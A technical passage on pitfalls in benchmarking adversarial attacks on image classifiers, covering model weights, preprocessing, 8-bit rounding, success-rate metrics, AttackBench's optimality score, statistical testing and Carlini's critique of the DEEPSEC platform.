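The larger ε in TransferAttack raises success rates, which helps separate weak attacks but makes strong ones harder to tell apart. In TA-Bench, plain I-FGSM examples crafted on ResNet-50 fool the other nine models only about 12% of the time on average, so an attack worse than I-FGSM can't score much lower. In TransferAttack's white-box results, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM all fool ResNet-50 between 99.6% and 100% of the time, a range too narrow to rank them.

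The step size and number of steps also favour different attacks. At ε = 8/255, a pixel moving one level per step reaches its limit in eight steps, so 100 steps let it cross the whole allowed range about six times. With ten steps of 1.6 levels, a pixel reaches ε = 16/255 only if it never reverses direction, which favours attacks with consistent steps, such as MI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks that converge faster also transfer better, but a ten-step limit would contribute to that pattern. TA-Bench's 100 steps largely remove this advantage, but they also give plain I-FGSM more steps in which to overfit the surrogate and DI 100 random versions of the image instead of ten.

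Using a single surrogate saves a lot of computation but favours attacks that suit it. Li and colleagues compared two attacks on a network's intermediate features, FIA and NAA, with I-FGSM as the base. FIA transferred better from ResNet-50 and VGG-19, while NAA transferred better from the other eight surrogates. They warn that testing only on ResNet and Inception models, as many earlier papers did, would have led to different conclusions. Someone who cares only about ResNets can still use a ResNet surrogate, as long as they limit their claims to ResNets.

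### Two sets of weights for the same ResNet-50

Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, offers two sets of weights for ResNet-50, so "torchvision ResNet-50" does not identify a single model. PyTorch lists an accuracy of 76.13% for the older set, IMAGENET1K_V1, and 80.858% for the newer one, IMAGENET1K_V2. The "DEFAULT" setting loads V2, while *pretrained=True*, used in older scripts, loads V1. Someone who updates an old script can therefore change the model without noticing.

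The old training recipe uses 90 passes through the training images and little augmentation beyond random crops and mirror images. The new recipe uses 600 passes and much heavier augmentation. It includes mixup, CutMix (which pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion) and label smoothing (which trains the network to be slightly less than certain of the correct class). Wang and colleagues recommend the new weights because of the stronger augmentation and the improved robustness they see in the updated models.

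Published FGSM results support them, though their set-ups differ. In *Observations on K-image Expansion of Image-Mixing Augmentation for Classification* (2021), a ResNet-50 trained without image mixing was only 14.34% accurate under white-box FGSM at ε = 8. Wang and colleagues used twice that ε, but FGSM fooled their ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time. If they followed their own advice, that result is for V2. The README of an earlier *TransferAttack* release lists a 96.1% success rate for white-box FGSM on ResNet-18, for which torchvision has only old-recipe weights. Depth alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the deeper ResNet-50 also did badly when trained without image mixing.

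Individual training techniques can also affect robustness. *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods* (2020) found that CutMix made ResNet-50 more robust to FGSM, and that label smoothing improved robustness in its ImageNet tests, which included corrupted and partly hidden images as well as FGSM. In the paper that introduced *mixup* (2017), a ResNet-101 trained with mixup was 2.7 times as robust to white-box FGSM as an ordinary ResNet-101, measured by error rate, but neither model withstood white-box I-FGSM.

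The same limit appears in TransferAttack, where I-FGSM fools the ResNet-50 99.6% of the time. The improvement in white-box robustness is therefore mostly against single-step attacks. I-FGSM beats FGSM by about 4 points on the old-recipe ResNet-18 but by about 50 points on the ResNet-50 of 2026. An experimenter could report that extra steps hardly matter or that they double the success rate, depending largely on which weights the code loaded.

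V2 is the sensible choice for new work because it is more accurate and is now the default. Comparisons with older papers also need V1. Models from other collections need equally exact names. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) gathered 48 ResNet-50 models that differ only in training, including V2 and several from timm, the collection that TA-Bench uses. Under the same PGD attack with a very small ε, the model with the original training had 18.39% accuracy, while some of the adversarially trained models had above 64%.

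Loading V1 weights in the attack script and V2 weights in the test script can also turn a white-box attack into a transfer attack. In the 2021 paper on image mixing, a plain ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 40.74% on PGD examples from an attacker who knew only the architecture, compared with 14.34% under one step of FGSM with the right weights. On an ordinary ResNet at ε = 8/255 or more, a white-box I-FGSM success rate well below 100% is a good reason to check which weights each script used.

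### The victim's preprocessing

Torchvision's two sets of weights also come with different preprocessing. For V1, the code resizes the shorter side of the image to 256 pixels and crops the central 224×224 square, which keeps about 88% of the shorter side. For V2, it resizes the shorter side to 232 pixels before the same crop, which keeps about 97%. According to PyTorch, there is no standard preprocessing, it can vary even between versions of the weights, and mistakes can lower accuracy.

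Using identical preprocessing for every model may suit some models better than others. Gavrikov and Keuper found that some earlier authors had tested with inconsistent preprocessing, so they resized to 256 pixels for all 48 of their models. That is the official setting for the V1 weights but not for V2. The simplest check is to compare the model's accuracy on the unattacked validation images with the published figure. Gavrikov and Keuper's baseline scored 76.15%, almost exactly PyTorch's figure for V1. A gap of a percentage point or more would suggest the wrong weights or preprocessing.

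In a transfer attack, the attacker submits an image, and the victim's own code then resizes and crops it. Li and colleagues found that many earlier papers fed adversarial examples straight into the victim or only resized them to fit. They generated I-FGSM examples on ResNet-50 and tested them with and without the victims' normal preprocessing. The preprocessing raised the victims' average accuracy from 86.16% to 87.79%. Because I-FGSM rarely fooled the victims in either case, this 1.63-point increase eliminated about 12% of its successes. Li and colleagues saw similar drops with other attacks and surrogates.

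Preprocessing can do far more damage than that. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) studied small changes to photographs that are meant to stop face-recognition systems from matching them to a person. Researchers usually test such changes by shrinking the whole photograph to the network's input size, but deployed systems find the face, align it to a template and crop it. Switching to this realistic process cut the success rate of the same MI-FGSM images from 54.8% to 24.3%. The success rate of a second attack, which the same researchers had designed earlier, fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%.

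The cause was mainly resampling. The realistic process samples the face on a grid about 1.28 times as fine as the one the attack used, and MI-FGSM's changes depend on the exact grid. Shifting the grid by half a pixel, with the same scale and crop, lowered MI-FGSM's score by up to 55.5 points and the second attack's by at most 3.5. DI, which resizes the image at random during the attack, lost almost nothing at any ε. Correct preprocessing also reversed a ranking. TIP-IM, the only method in the survey that aligns faces when testing, did better under the realistic process, while MI-FGSM did worse.

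These numbers don't carry over directly to ImageNet. A ResNet-50 victim that resizes a 224-pixel adversarial example to 256 pixels enlarges it by a factor of only 1.14, and classifying an object is a different task from matching a face. But the resampling is similar, so skipping the victim's preprocessing probably inflates the success rate of MI-FGSM more than that of DI. The loss also depends on ε. In a smaller test by Parlayıcı and colleagues, the realistic process lowered MI-FGSM's success rate by 2.7 points at ε = 8/255, 22.2 points at 16/255 and 5.2 points at 32/255. At the smallest ε the attack had hardly any successes to lose, and at the largest it was strong enough for most of them to survive. An experimenter who tests preprocessing at only one ε can therefore easily underestimate its effect.

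White-box attacks need different treatment because the attacker knows the preprocessing. Resizing the image after an attack that ignored the resizing would only make the attack look weak. Evaluators can either crop the clean image first, attack the 224×224 result and feed it to the model without resizing it again, or make the resizing part of the model so that the gradients account for it. Parlayıcı and colleagues took the second approach for face alignment in their transfer tests, which removed most of the drop caused by the resampling mismatch. The largest gain was 50.2 points, for plain MI-FGSM.

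The last step of preprocessing can change ε unnoticed. Torchvision's code scales pixel values to between 0 and 1, subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If the attack adds its perturbation after this division, ε = 8/255 corresponds to a change of only 8 × 0.225 = 1.8 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale, instead of 8. Treating the subtraction and division as the model's first layer, and attacking the pixel values before that layer, avoids this error.

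The experimenter can easily detect this error by computing the largest difference between the clean and attacked images, which should equal ε for FGSM. But the clean image must have been resized in exactly the same way as the attacked one. Parlayıcı and colleagues measured a largest change of 16.00/255 in their own files when they resized the originals with the correct interpolation method, and 53/255 with another method.

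### Saving adversarial examples as 8-bit images

Attack code works with fractional colour values, but in practice the victim usually receives a file with whole-number values. Wang and colleagues point out that several studies test the fractional version, and recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG files before testing. PNG is better for a comparison because it stores the rounded values exactly. JPG compression changes the pixels again, can push some of them beyond ε, and has a quality setting that every study would have to match.

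Rounding doesn't always change the image. If the original pixel values are whole numbers and ε is a whole number of levels, FGSM also produces whole numbers, so saving the image doesn't change the perturbation. The same is true of I-FGSM with steps of one level, as in TA-Bench.

Ten steps of 1.6 levels, as in TransferAttack, usually produce fractions. Suppose that a pixel moves up u times and down 10 − u times without reaching black or white. Its total change is

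1.6 × (2u − 10) levels

so the possible changes are 0, ±3.2, ±6.4, ±9.6, ±12.8 and ±16. Rounding turns these into 0, ±3, ±6, ±10, ±13 and ±16. Pixels that end at their original value or at the full ε stay as they are, and the others shift by at most 0.4 of a level. These shifts are small compared with ε = 16 and have no particular relation to the victim's gradient, so they should act like weak random noise. If saving the images changes the success rate by several points, the likely cause is a bug.

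One such bug is cutting off the fraction instead of rounding, as direct conversion to 8-bit integers normally does. A change of +12.8 then becomes +12, while −12.8 becomes −13, so the image gets slightly darker overall. The bug can even affect FGSM with a whole-number ε. With ε = 16, a pixel that should move from 100 to 84 may be computed as 83.99999 and stored as 83, which exceeds the limit by one level.

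Pixel values can also become fractional before the first step, either from PGD's random start or from resizing the clean image without rounding the result. TransferAttack shrinks its images from 299 to 224 pixels, so the order of operations matters there. The safest procedure is to resize the clean image, round it, save it and only then attack it.

Saving images to 8 bits makes white-box attacks harder to compare, because the smallest possible change to a pixel is one level, or 1/255. Gavrikov and Keuper chose ε = 0.5/255 for their PGD attack because models without adversarial training are so easy to fool, and it still lowered their baseline's accuracy from 76.15% to 18.39%. An 8-bit file can't store that half-level change. At ε = 1/255 the accuracy would presumably be even lower, which leaves little room to tell strong white-box attacks apart. Experimenters can use fractional changes without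 claiming that the attack would still work after the image is saved to an 8-bit file, or they can compare attacks on adversarially trained models, where larger values of ε still leave room for differences.

### Errors that land in related classes

Even with the right images, weights and files, an untargeted attack on ImageNet may succeed only by making the classifier mistake one dog breed for another, since more than 100 of the ImageNet classes are dog breeds.

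Ozbulak and colleagues examined which classes such errors fall into. They ran PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack on seven models and collected 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a model other than the one used to make them. About 71% were misclassified into one of the top five classes predicted for the unattacked image, and about 60% into one of the top three, so most of the errors were classes that already looked plausible before the attack.

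They also used ImageNet's class hierarchy to check whether the wrong class belonged to the same group as the right one. Larger groups contain more errors by chance, so the last column gives the share of errors that would stay in the group if every wrong class were equally likely.

| Group of the original image | Classes in the group | Errors that stayed in the group | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
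| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Insects | 27 | 56.9% | 2.6% |
| Felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |

The exact percentages may not apply to other experiments. Ozbulak and colleagues allowed PGD a very large ε of 38/255, checked the image after every step and stopped once it became adversarial. A perturbed image is likely to enter a neighbouring class first, so stopping early probably increases the share of related errors. An attack that always runs for ten or 100 steps may push some images further away. Still, the pattern held for both attacks and all seven models, and the results were far from chance.

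Some of these errors may be correct predictions, because ImageNet gives each validation image a single label even though many pictures contain several objects or fit more than one class. Gavrikov and Keuper's baseline scored 76.15% with the original labels and 86.50% with a newer set that corrects mistakes and allows several labels per image. An attack could therefore count as successful when it only moves the prediction from one acceptable label to another.

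Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether confusing two brown dogs should count as much as misreading a road sign, and say it depends on the context. Every wrong class counts if you only want to know whether a prediction can change, but most dog-to-dog errors are irrelevant if you are worried about harm.

Related errors can also affect the ranking of attacks. In an invented example, attack A fools the victim on 60% of the images, with 80% of those errors in related classes, while attack B fools it on 50%, with 60% in related classes. A has the higher overall success rate, but it causes unrelated errors on only 12% of the images, compared with 20% for B. Experimenters can check for this by saving the predicted class for every image and reporting a second success rate that excludes errors within the same group of related classes. This analysis requires no further gradient calls, and Ozbulak and colleagues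 published an easy-to-use version of the class hierarchy for it.

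## Choosing the measure of success and judging differences between attacks

An attack must perturb each correctly classified image by some minimum distance to make the model misclassify it. The usual measures of success summarize these distances differently, and they can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders. The table shows this with invented distances, in units of 1/255, for two attacks on four images.

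| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

### Success rate, median and curve

The success rate at ε is the share of images whose distance is at most ε:

ASR(ε) = (number of images with dᵢ ≤ ε) / N

At ε = 1/255, A fools one of the four images and B fools none. At 3/255, B fools three and A fools two. They tie at 2/255 and 5/255, so a paper that tests a single ε could report that A wins, that B wins or that they are equal. A success rate also ignores how badly an attack failed. At ε = 5/255, A's distance of 8 on the last image counts the same as a distance of 80 would.

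The median smallest perturbation is the ε at which an attack succeeds on half of the images, which is 2/255 for both A and B. (The textbook median, which averages the two middle values, is 3.5/255 for A and 2.5/255 for B, but with thousands of images the two definitions agree.) The median depends only on the middle of the list, so it isn't affected by how much perturbation the hardest images need. It doesn't exist if an attack fails on more than half of the images. Some experimenters then take the median over the successes alone, which favors attacks that only work on easy images. By that measure, an attack that succeeded only on image 1, at 1/255, would beat both A and B.

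A curve of robust accuracy against ε shows both the success rate at each ε and the median ε needed for an attack to succeed. The curve starts at the model's accuracy on unattacked images (its clean accuracy) and falls as ε grows. The success rate is one minus the robust accuracy when every image starts out correctly classified, and the median is the ε at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve doesn't show which images each attack succeeded on or how many gradient calls it needed.

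*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* used such curves as its main evidence when it tested 15 attacks on 16 models. It strongly advised other researchers to use them too, because the order of two models often changed with ε. This happened with two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, PGD-AT and TRADES. Under white-box I-FGSM at 8/255, TRADES had an accuracy of 56.8% and PGD-AT 48.3%. TRADES also had the larger median perturbation, at about 9.4/255 against 7.7/255. But their curves cross under white-box attacks, with TRADES ahead at ε = 0.05 (about 13/255) and behind at 0.15 (about 38/255). The crossing can't be seen from either the accuracy at 8/255 or the median perturbation.

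Two attacks can look equally strong on one measure and differ on another. In the transfer tests on an ordinary ResNet-56, the model's accuracy at 8/255 was 72.9% under FGSM and 73.3% under DI, so the two look about equally strong. But the median perturbation was about 17/255 for FGSM and 13/255 for DI, so DI is clearly stronger at larger sizes.

When two curves cross, ranking the attacks requires reducing each curve to a number again. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks*, plotted success on CIFAR-10 against the Euclidean length of the perturbation. They found that the curves of I-FGSM and MI-FGSM cross near 100% success, and that MI-FGSM does better below the crossing and I-FGSM above it. They propose measuring the area under each curve over a stated range. They divide the range into 5, 10 or 20 parts, keep the best result in each part from several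 attack settings, and either join the points with straight lines or fit a fifth-order polynomial. Straight lines are safer, because a fifth-order polynomial has six coefficients, which five points cannot determine, and it can bend downwards where the best achievable success rate cannot fall.

The choice of range can still determine which attack ranks higher. In the example above, attack A ranks higher by area when the range ends at 2/255, but B does when it ends at 8/255. Experimenters should therefore fix the range before they see any results.

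### AttackBench and its optimality score

Cinà and colleagues based a full ranking of attacks on such curves in AttackBench, published at AAAI in 2025. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks on CIFAR-10 and on 5,000 random ImageNet validation images. The ImageNet models were an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained networks.

AttackBench places a wrapper around the model and leaves the attack's code unchanged. The wrapper counts every forward and backward pass for each image. After 2,000 passes, it returns the correct class as the prediction and zero as the gradient, so the attack keeps running without an error but makes no further progress. The wrapper also saves the closest adversarial example the attack has tried. Many implementations return only their last image, which may be further from the original than an earlier success, or may not fool the model at all. AttackBench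 therefore measures the best example an attack found, and someone who uses the implementation's own output can get a worse result.

FGSM, I-FGSM and PGD need a fixed ε, while the curve needs the smallest ε that works. To find it under the ℓ∞ limit, Cinà and colleagues start at 1/255 and double ε after each failure or halve it after each success. Once they have one failure and one success, they repeatedly test the midpoint between the largest ε that failed and the smallest that worked. If an attack succeeds on an image from 5/255 upwards, the ten trials would be 1, 2, 4, 8, 6, 5, 4.5, 4.75, 4.875 and 4.9375, in units of 1/255. The search divides the 2,000 passes among these trials, so I-FGSM gets about 100 steps at each ε, whereas an attack designed to minimize the perturbation can use 1,000 steps in a single run.

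The search assumes that if an attack succeeds at one ε, it also succeeds at every larger ε. FGSM can violate this assumption because its single step may jump over a small region where the model misclassifies the image. On AttackBench's curve, a success at 4/255 also counts at 8/255, even if FGSM fails when run at 8/255. The curve can therefore show a higher success rate than an ordinary test at the same ε.

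To score an attack, AttackBench compares it with an imaginary best attack that uses the smallest distance found by any attack in the pool for each image. Let ρ be the model's clean accuracy, ε₀ the smallest ε at which the best attack leaves no image correctly classified, and Area(a) the area under attack a's robust accuracy curve from 0 to ε₀. The "local optimality" of a on one model is

score(a) = (ρ · ε₀ − Area(a)) / (ρ · ε₀ − Area(best))

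An attack that matches the best one on every image scores 1, and an attack that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0. (The published formula prints ρ(ε₀) instead of ρ, but the accompanying text makes clear that it means clean accuracy.)

The score is easy to compute by hand. Each correctly classified image adds to the area until ε reaches the image's distance d, so it contributes ε₀ − d to the numerator, or nothing if d exceeds ε₀. In the four-image example, the best distances are 1, 2, 3 and 6, so ε₀ = 6.

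| Image | A: 6 − d | B: 6 − d | Best: 6 − d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 11 | 12 |

A scores 10/12, or 0.83, and B scores 11/12, or 0.92. B scores higher because its two-level advantage on image 3 outweighs A's one-level advantage on image 1. B's smaller distance on image 4 does not raise its score, because that image breaks only at ε₀.

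This last detail is a weakness because a single hard image sets ε₀ for all the others. If a third attack broke image 4 at 3/255, ε₀ would drop from 6 to 3. A would then score 1.00 and B 0.67, although neither attack had changed. If the test set instead had a fifth image that both attacks could break only at 60/255, the original scores would rise to 0.98 and 0.996. The ranking should be much steadier with 5,000 images than with four, but a few very hard images can still push the scores of all the good attacks towards 1. This may partly explain why the five best ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet all score between 97% and 99.2%.

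An attack's score also depends on which other attacks are in the pool. Cinà and colleagues dropped implementations that had done badly on CIFAR-10 before moving to ImageNet, where they ran only ten under the ℓ∞ limit. The "best attack" on ImageNet is therefore the best of those ten, and adding a stronger one would lower most existing scores. Publishing the distance for every image, as AttackBench's file format allows, lets others recompute the score with a larger pool or a different range of ε.

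### Which images belong in the denominator

Every model misclassifies some images before any attack, and papers differ in how they handle these images. Wang and colleagues include them in their success rate, so images the victim model already misclassified count as successes. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* counts only images the model classified correctly before the attack. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) used 5,000 ImageNet images that all of its models classified correctly, a design Li and colleagues later adopted for TA-Bench.

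With Wang and colleagues' definition, the victim's clean error rate acts as a floor. If the victim misclassifies a share f of the clean images, and the attack fools it on a share s of the rest, the reported success rate is

R = f + (1 − f) · s

assuming that the attack never turns a wrong prediction into a right one. Solving for s gives (R − f) / (1 − f).

In the 2026 TransferAttack results, a floor on the success rate probably explains the strange numbers for the adversarially trained victim. FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM, DI, TI, SI and Admix all have success rates between 39.7% and 41.9% on that model, but they range from 15.7% to 58.2% on Swin, an ordinary vision transformer. Taken literally, the results mean that I-FGSM fools the model trained to resist attacks more often (39.7%) than it fools the ordinary VGG-16 (36.5%).

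Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy enough to produce such a floor. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) lists a clean accuracy of 76.15% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 73.73% for one trained at ε = 0.5/255 and 72.05% for one trained at 1/255. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) gives the same figures for the two adversarially trained models and adds 63.86% at 4/255 and 54.53% at 8/255. Wang and colleagues take their victim model from Wong, Rice and Kolter's work on "fast" adversarial training. The ResNet-50 released with that work, also a target in *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (2024), was trained at 4/255. If it is about as accurate as the other ResNet-50 trained at 4/255, it misclassifies roughly 36% of clean validation images.

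Most of the targeted attacks succeed on the adversarially trained victim at most 0.3% of the time, which fits this explanation because an error on a clean image rarely lands in the class the attacker chose. This is weaker evidence, because targeted attacks also do very badly against NRP, a defence that cleans the image first, and the untargeted success rates on NRP vary a good deal.

The exact floor is uncertain because the benchmark's 1,000 images are not the validation set. It should be close to 38.4%, the lowest success rate of any untargeted attack on this victim. If f = 38.4%, I-FGSM fools the victim on about 2.1% of the images it had classified correctly, and VMI-FGSM on about 5.7%. This is nearly a threefold difference, although the raw success rates are both around 40% and differ by only 2.2 points. Running the victim once on the 1,000 clean images would give the exact floor, and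 every transfer table should include that result as a row.

The floor set by images the victim already misclassifies rarely changes the order of two attacks on the same victim and images, but it distorts comparisons between victims and averages over them. Counting only correctly classified images removes the floor, but then each victim has its own test set. Using only images that all victims classify correctly removes the floor and keeps the test set the same, but it excludes the harder images. AttackBench's score doesn't require either filter, because a misclassified image has a distance of zero under every attack and cancels out of the fraction.

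The denominator can also depend on the surrogate. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reported both a transfer rate, computed only over adversarial examples that had fooled the surrogate, and the victim's error rate on all the images the attack produced. The two measures can rank attacks differently. For example, one attack might fool the surrogate on 500 of 1,000 images and the victim on 200 of those 500, while another fools the surrogate on all 1,000 and the victim on 300. The first attack has the higher transfer rate (40% versus 30%), but the second fools the victim more often unless the first also fools it on at least 100 of the images that did not fool the surrogate. Since an attacker would usually submit every image, the rate over all images is better for ranking attacks.

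### How large a difference is meaningful?

A success rate measured on 1,000 images is an estimate of the rate on all similar images. Its approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

At p = 40%, this gives ±3.0 points for 1,000 images and ±1.4 for 5,000.

The simple formula breaks down near 0% and 100%, where white-box results often lie. For an attack that fools the model on all 1,000 images, it gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which avoids this, is

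(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval runs from 99.6% to 100% in this case. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) used Wilson intervals for attacks on large multimodal models, with only 100 images per victim model. One attack succeeded on 85% of the images, with an interval from 76.7% to 90.7%, so the paper urges caution about that attack's one-point lead over a rival.

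Comparing two such intervals is a poor way to compare two attacks, because both attacks normally run on the same images. Some images are easy for both and some are hard for both, and neither kind helps to decide which attack is better. McNemar's test uses only the images on which the attacks disagree. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which used it to compare models on the same prompts, gives the formula

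χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the two kinds of disagreement. Here are invented results for two attacks on 1,000 images.

| | Second attack succeeds | Second attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| First attack succeeds | 340 | 60 |
| First attack fails | 43 | 557 |

The success rates are 40.0% and 38.3%. The test compares 60 with 43, which gives χ² = 17² / 103 = 2.81 and p ≈ 0.09. If the attacks were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time. The exact version of the test, which is preferable when disagreements are few, gives p ≈ 0.11. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to +3.7 points, so the first attack may well be better, but the data don't establish it.

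Treating the two rates as coming from different images would give p ≈ 0.44 and discard most of the information. Using more images also makes the difference easier to detect. With 5,000 images and the same proportions, the counts would be 300 and 215, and p would fall to about 0.0002.

Published tables rarely allow this calculation. Wang and colleagues report that MI-FGSM fools Inception-v3 on 37.4% of their 1,000 images and NI-FGSM on 38.9%, a gap of 15 images. If the two attacks' outcomes differ on only 40 images, p is about 0.02, but if they differ on 200, it is about 0.29. The two percentages don't show how many images differ. *ARMOR++* (2026), which studies attacks on deepfake detectors, handles this sensibly by running an exact McNemar test where it has the result for each image and not counting a comparison as formally tested where it has only the totals.

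A paired test requires both attacks to be measured on the same images. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (2024) uses paired tests for measures taken on the same adversarial examples and independent tests when the sets differ. Two attacks usually succeed on different images, so comparing a property of successful examples only, such as their Euclidean length, usually breaks the pairing. Experimenters can restore it by comparing only the images on which both attacks succeeded, but the result then applies only to those images.

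Testing many pairs also produces false discoveries. Ten attacks form 45 pairs, so if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still appear to differ at the usual 5% threshold. The study of language-model guardrails also made 45 comparisons and divided its threshold by 45, to 0.0011. *ARMOR++* used the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which is less strict but offers the same protection, for its 12 comparisons with earlier attacks.

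None of these calculations accounts for the choice of models. A p-value of 0.0002 on one ResNet-50 surrogate is strong evidence about that surrogate, but not about ResNets in general.

### Random seeds

FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM give the same result every time, apart from small numerical differences on a GPU. PGD, DI, Admix, VMI-FGSM and GGS use random numbers, so a second run will fool the classifier on a somewhat different set of images. A single run can make one of these attacks look better or worse than it usually is.

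*ARMOR++* ran each method with three seeds, combined the results by taking the majority result for each image, and reported the variation between seeds separately. It computed its intervals from the number of images, not three times that number, which is correct because three runs on one image do not provide three independent images.

The method of combining seeds also changes what the success rate means. In an extreme case, every image has a 40% chance of being broken on each run, independently of the other runs. The average success rate over three seeds is then 40%. The majority rule gives 35%, since at least two of the three runs must succeed. Counting an image as broken if any run succeeds gives 78%. Real images are more consistent than this, so the three figures will usually be closer.

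The average success rate across random runs is the natural choice for comparing attacks that an attacker would run once. For PGD with restarts, it is appropriate to count an image as a success if any restart succeeds, as long as the deterministic attack it is compared with gets the same total number of gradient calls.

### Averages over models and the strongest attack per image

AttackBench ranks attacks by "global optimality", the plain average of their scores over all models. Such an average is informative if the models resemble those the reader cares about and an attack's advantage is similar across them. On ImageNet, three of AttackBench's four models are adversarially trained, so its average mostly reflects performance against such models.

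The averages in TransferAttack's tables need more care because they include the white-box result on the surrogate, ResNet-50. With the surrogate included, FGSM averages 30.3% and I-FGSM 27.7%. Over the 12 victims alone, the averages are 28.7% and 21.7%. I-FGSM's near-perfect white-box score therefore narrows the gap from 7.0 points to 2.6.

Two attacks can also have similar average success rates but perform very differently on individual models. Adding TI to MI-FGSM raises the average only from 38.3% to 38.8%, but success falls from 28.1% to 19.0% on Swin and rises from 13.3% to 32.3% on DiffPure, a defence that uses a diffusion model to clean the image. Whether TI is worth adding depends on the victim model, so the results for each model should always accompany the average.

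When the goal is to measure a model's robustness rather than to rank attacks, combining the attacks is better than averaging their success rates, because an image is vulnerable if any attack breaks it. In the McNemar example, the two attacks succeed on 40.0% and 38.3% of the images, but together they break 340 + 60 + 43 = 443 images, or 44.3%. If the model had classified all 1,000 images correctly before the attacks, its robust accuracy is at most 55.7%. Using the first attack alone would give 60.0%, and averaging the two would give 60.9%. Cinà and colleagues also recommend combining attacks, because no single attack in their pool found the smallest perturbation for every image.

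The combined success rate suits white-box evaluation, where the tester can check each result on the model itself. A transfer attacker may have only one attempt and no way of knowing which attack's image will fool the victim model, so the relevant measure in that case is the success rate of a single attack chosen in advance.

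## Checking that the code runs the attack it names

A comparison is invalid if the code doesn't compute the attack it names, even if the images, weights and measures are good. A faulty attack usually runs without crashing and returns slightly altered images, some of which fool the model. The only symptom may be a success rate that is too low, and the experimenter often doesn't know how high it should be.

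### The DEEPSEC platform

Ling and colleagues built DEEPSEC to compare 16 attacks and 13 defences in one framework, and presented it at the 2019 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They rewrote existing attacks and defences to fit a common interface. Carlini examined four of the attacks and one defence in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (2019), and found at least one significant flaw in each. All four attacks had lower success rates than they should have had.

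| Attack | DEEPSEC's success rate | Success rate elsewhere | Source of the second figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's own code, on DEEPSEC's model |
| JSMA, which changes only a few pixels | 76% | 95% | The official version in the CleverHans library |
| BIM (I-FGSM), ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published work |
| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published work |

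The FGSM result on MNIST digits (with pixel values from 0 to 1) is the strongest evidence because both versions attacked the same model. The BIM and PGD comparisons are weaker because the earlier work may have used a network that was easier to attack.

Carlini also ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times and got an average success rate of 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. The published 30.4% was therefore a normal result for this code, while 66% is almost five standard deviations above the average.

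The spread is also suspicious because FGSM uses no random numbers, so 16 runs with the same weights and images should give the same result. Drawing 1,000 new images for each run would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points, and a standard deviation of 6.8 points would require samples of only 48 images. The critique doesn't identify the cause of the spread or of the low average. With this much variation, two attacks that each ran once would have to differ by about 19 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

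Carlini's earlier draft of the critique describes a way to check an attack against a library written for a different framework. DEEPSEC used PyTorch, while CleverHans supported only TensorFlow, so Carlini copied DEEPSEC's weights into a TensorFlow model. The two models gave the same prediction with the same confidence on every training and test image, which ruled out a copying error. Carlini then ran CleverHans's FGSM on the copy and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the original PyTorch model. These fooled the original model far more often than DEEPSEC's own FGSM examples did, so the fault had to be in DEEPSEC's attack, not the model.

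Carlini checked one defence, adversarial training with PGD. DEEPSEC's version mixed clean images into the training, used a smaller network than the method calls for, and trained for 20 passes through the data instead of 83. These differences may be why DEEPSEC ranked it below a weaker form of adversarial training.

DEEPSEC's experimental design also had problems that correct code would not have fixed. For example, it tested defences only with adversarial examples that had already fooled the undefended model. LLC, a single-step attack that aims for the class the model considers least likely, had fooled that model on 134 of 1,000 images, so its 39% success rate against PGD adversarial training represents about 52 images. ILLC, the iterative version, had fooled it on all 1,000, so its 16.3% represents 163. The table makes LLC look like the better attack, although ILLC had more than three times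 as many confirmed successes.

Ling and colleagues computed the examples on an undefended model, so these were also transfer attacks, although they described the setting as white-box. In a GitHub thread that Carlini opened, *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (2019), they said that their paper assumes from the start an attacker who knows the model but is unaware of any defence. They also argued that adapting an attack to each defence depends on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove a given adaptation is the best one. They pointed out that users can attack most of the defended models by swapping the model file.

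Running the unmodified attack on the defended model takes little skill. They are right that no adaptation is provably the best, but that doesn't justify skipping this test. Carlini replied that the paper should describe its results as transfer results wherever it draws general conclusions. A speaker at another security conference had already quoted the paper to argue that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

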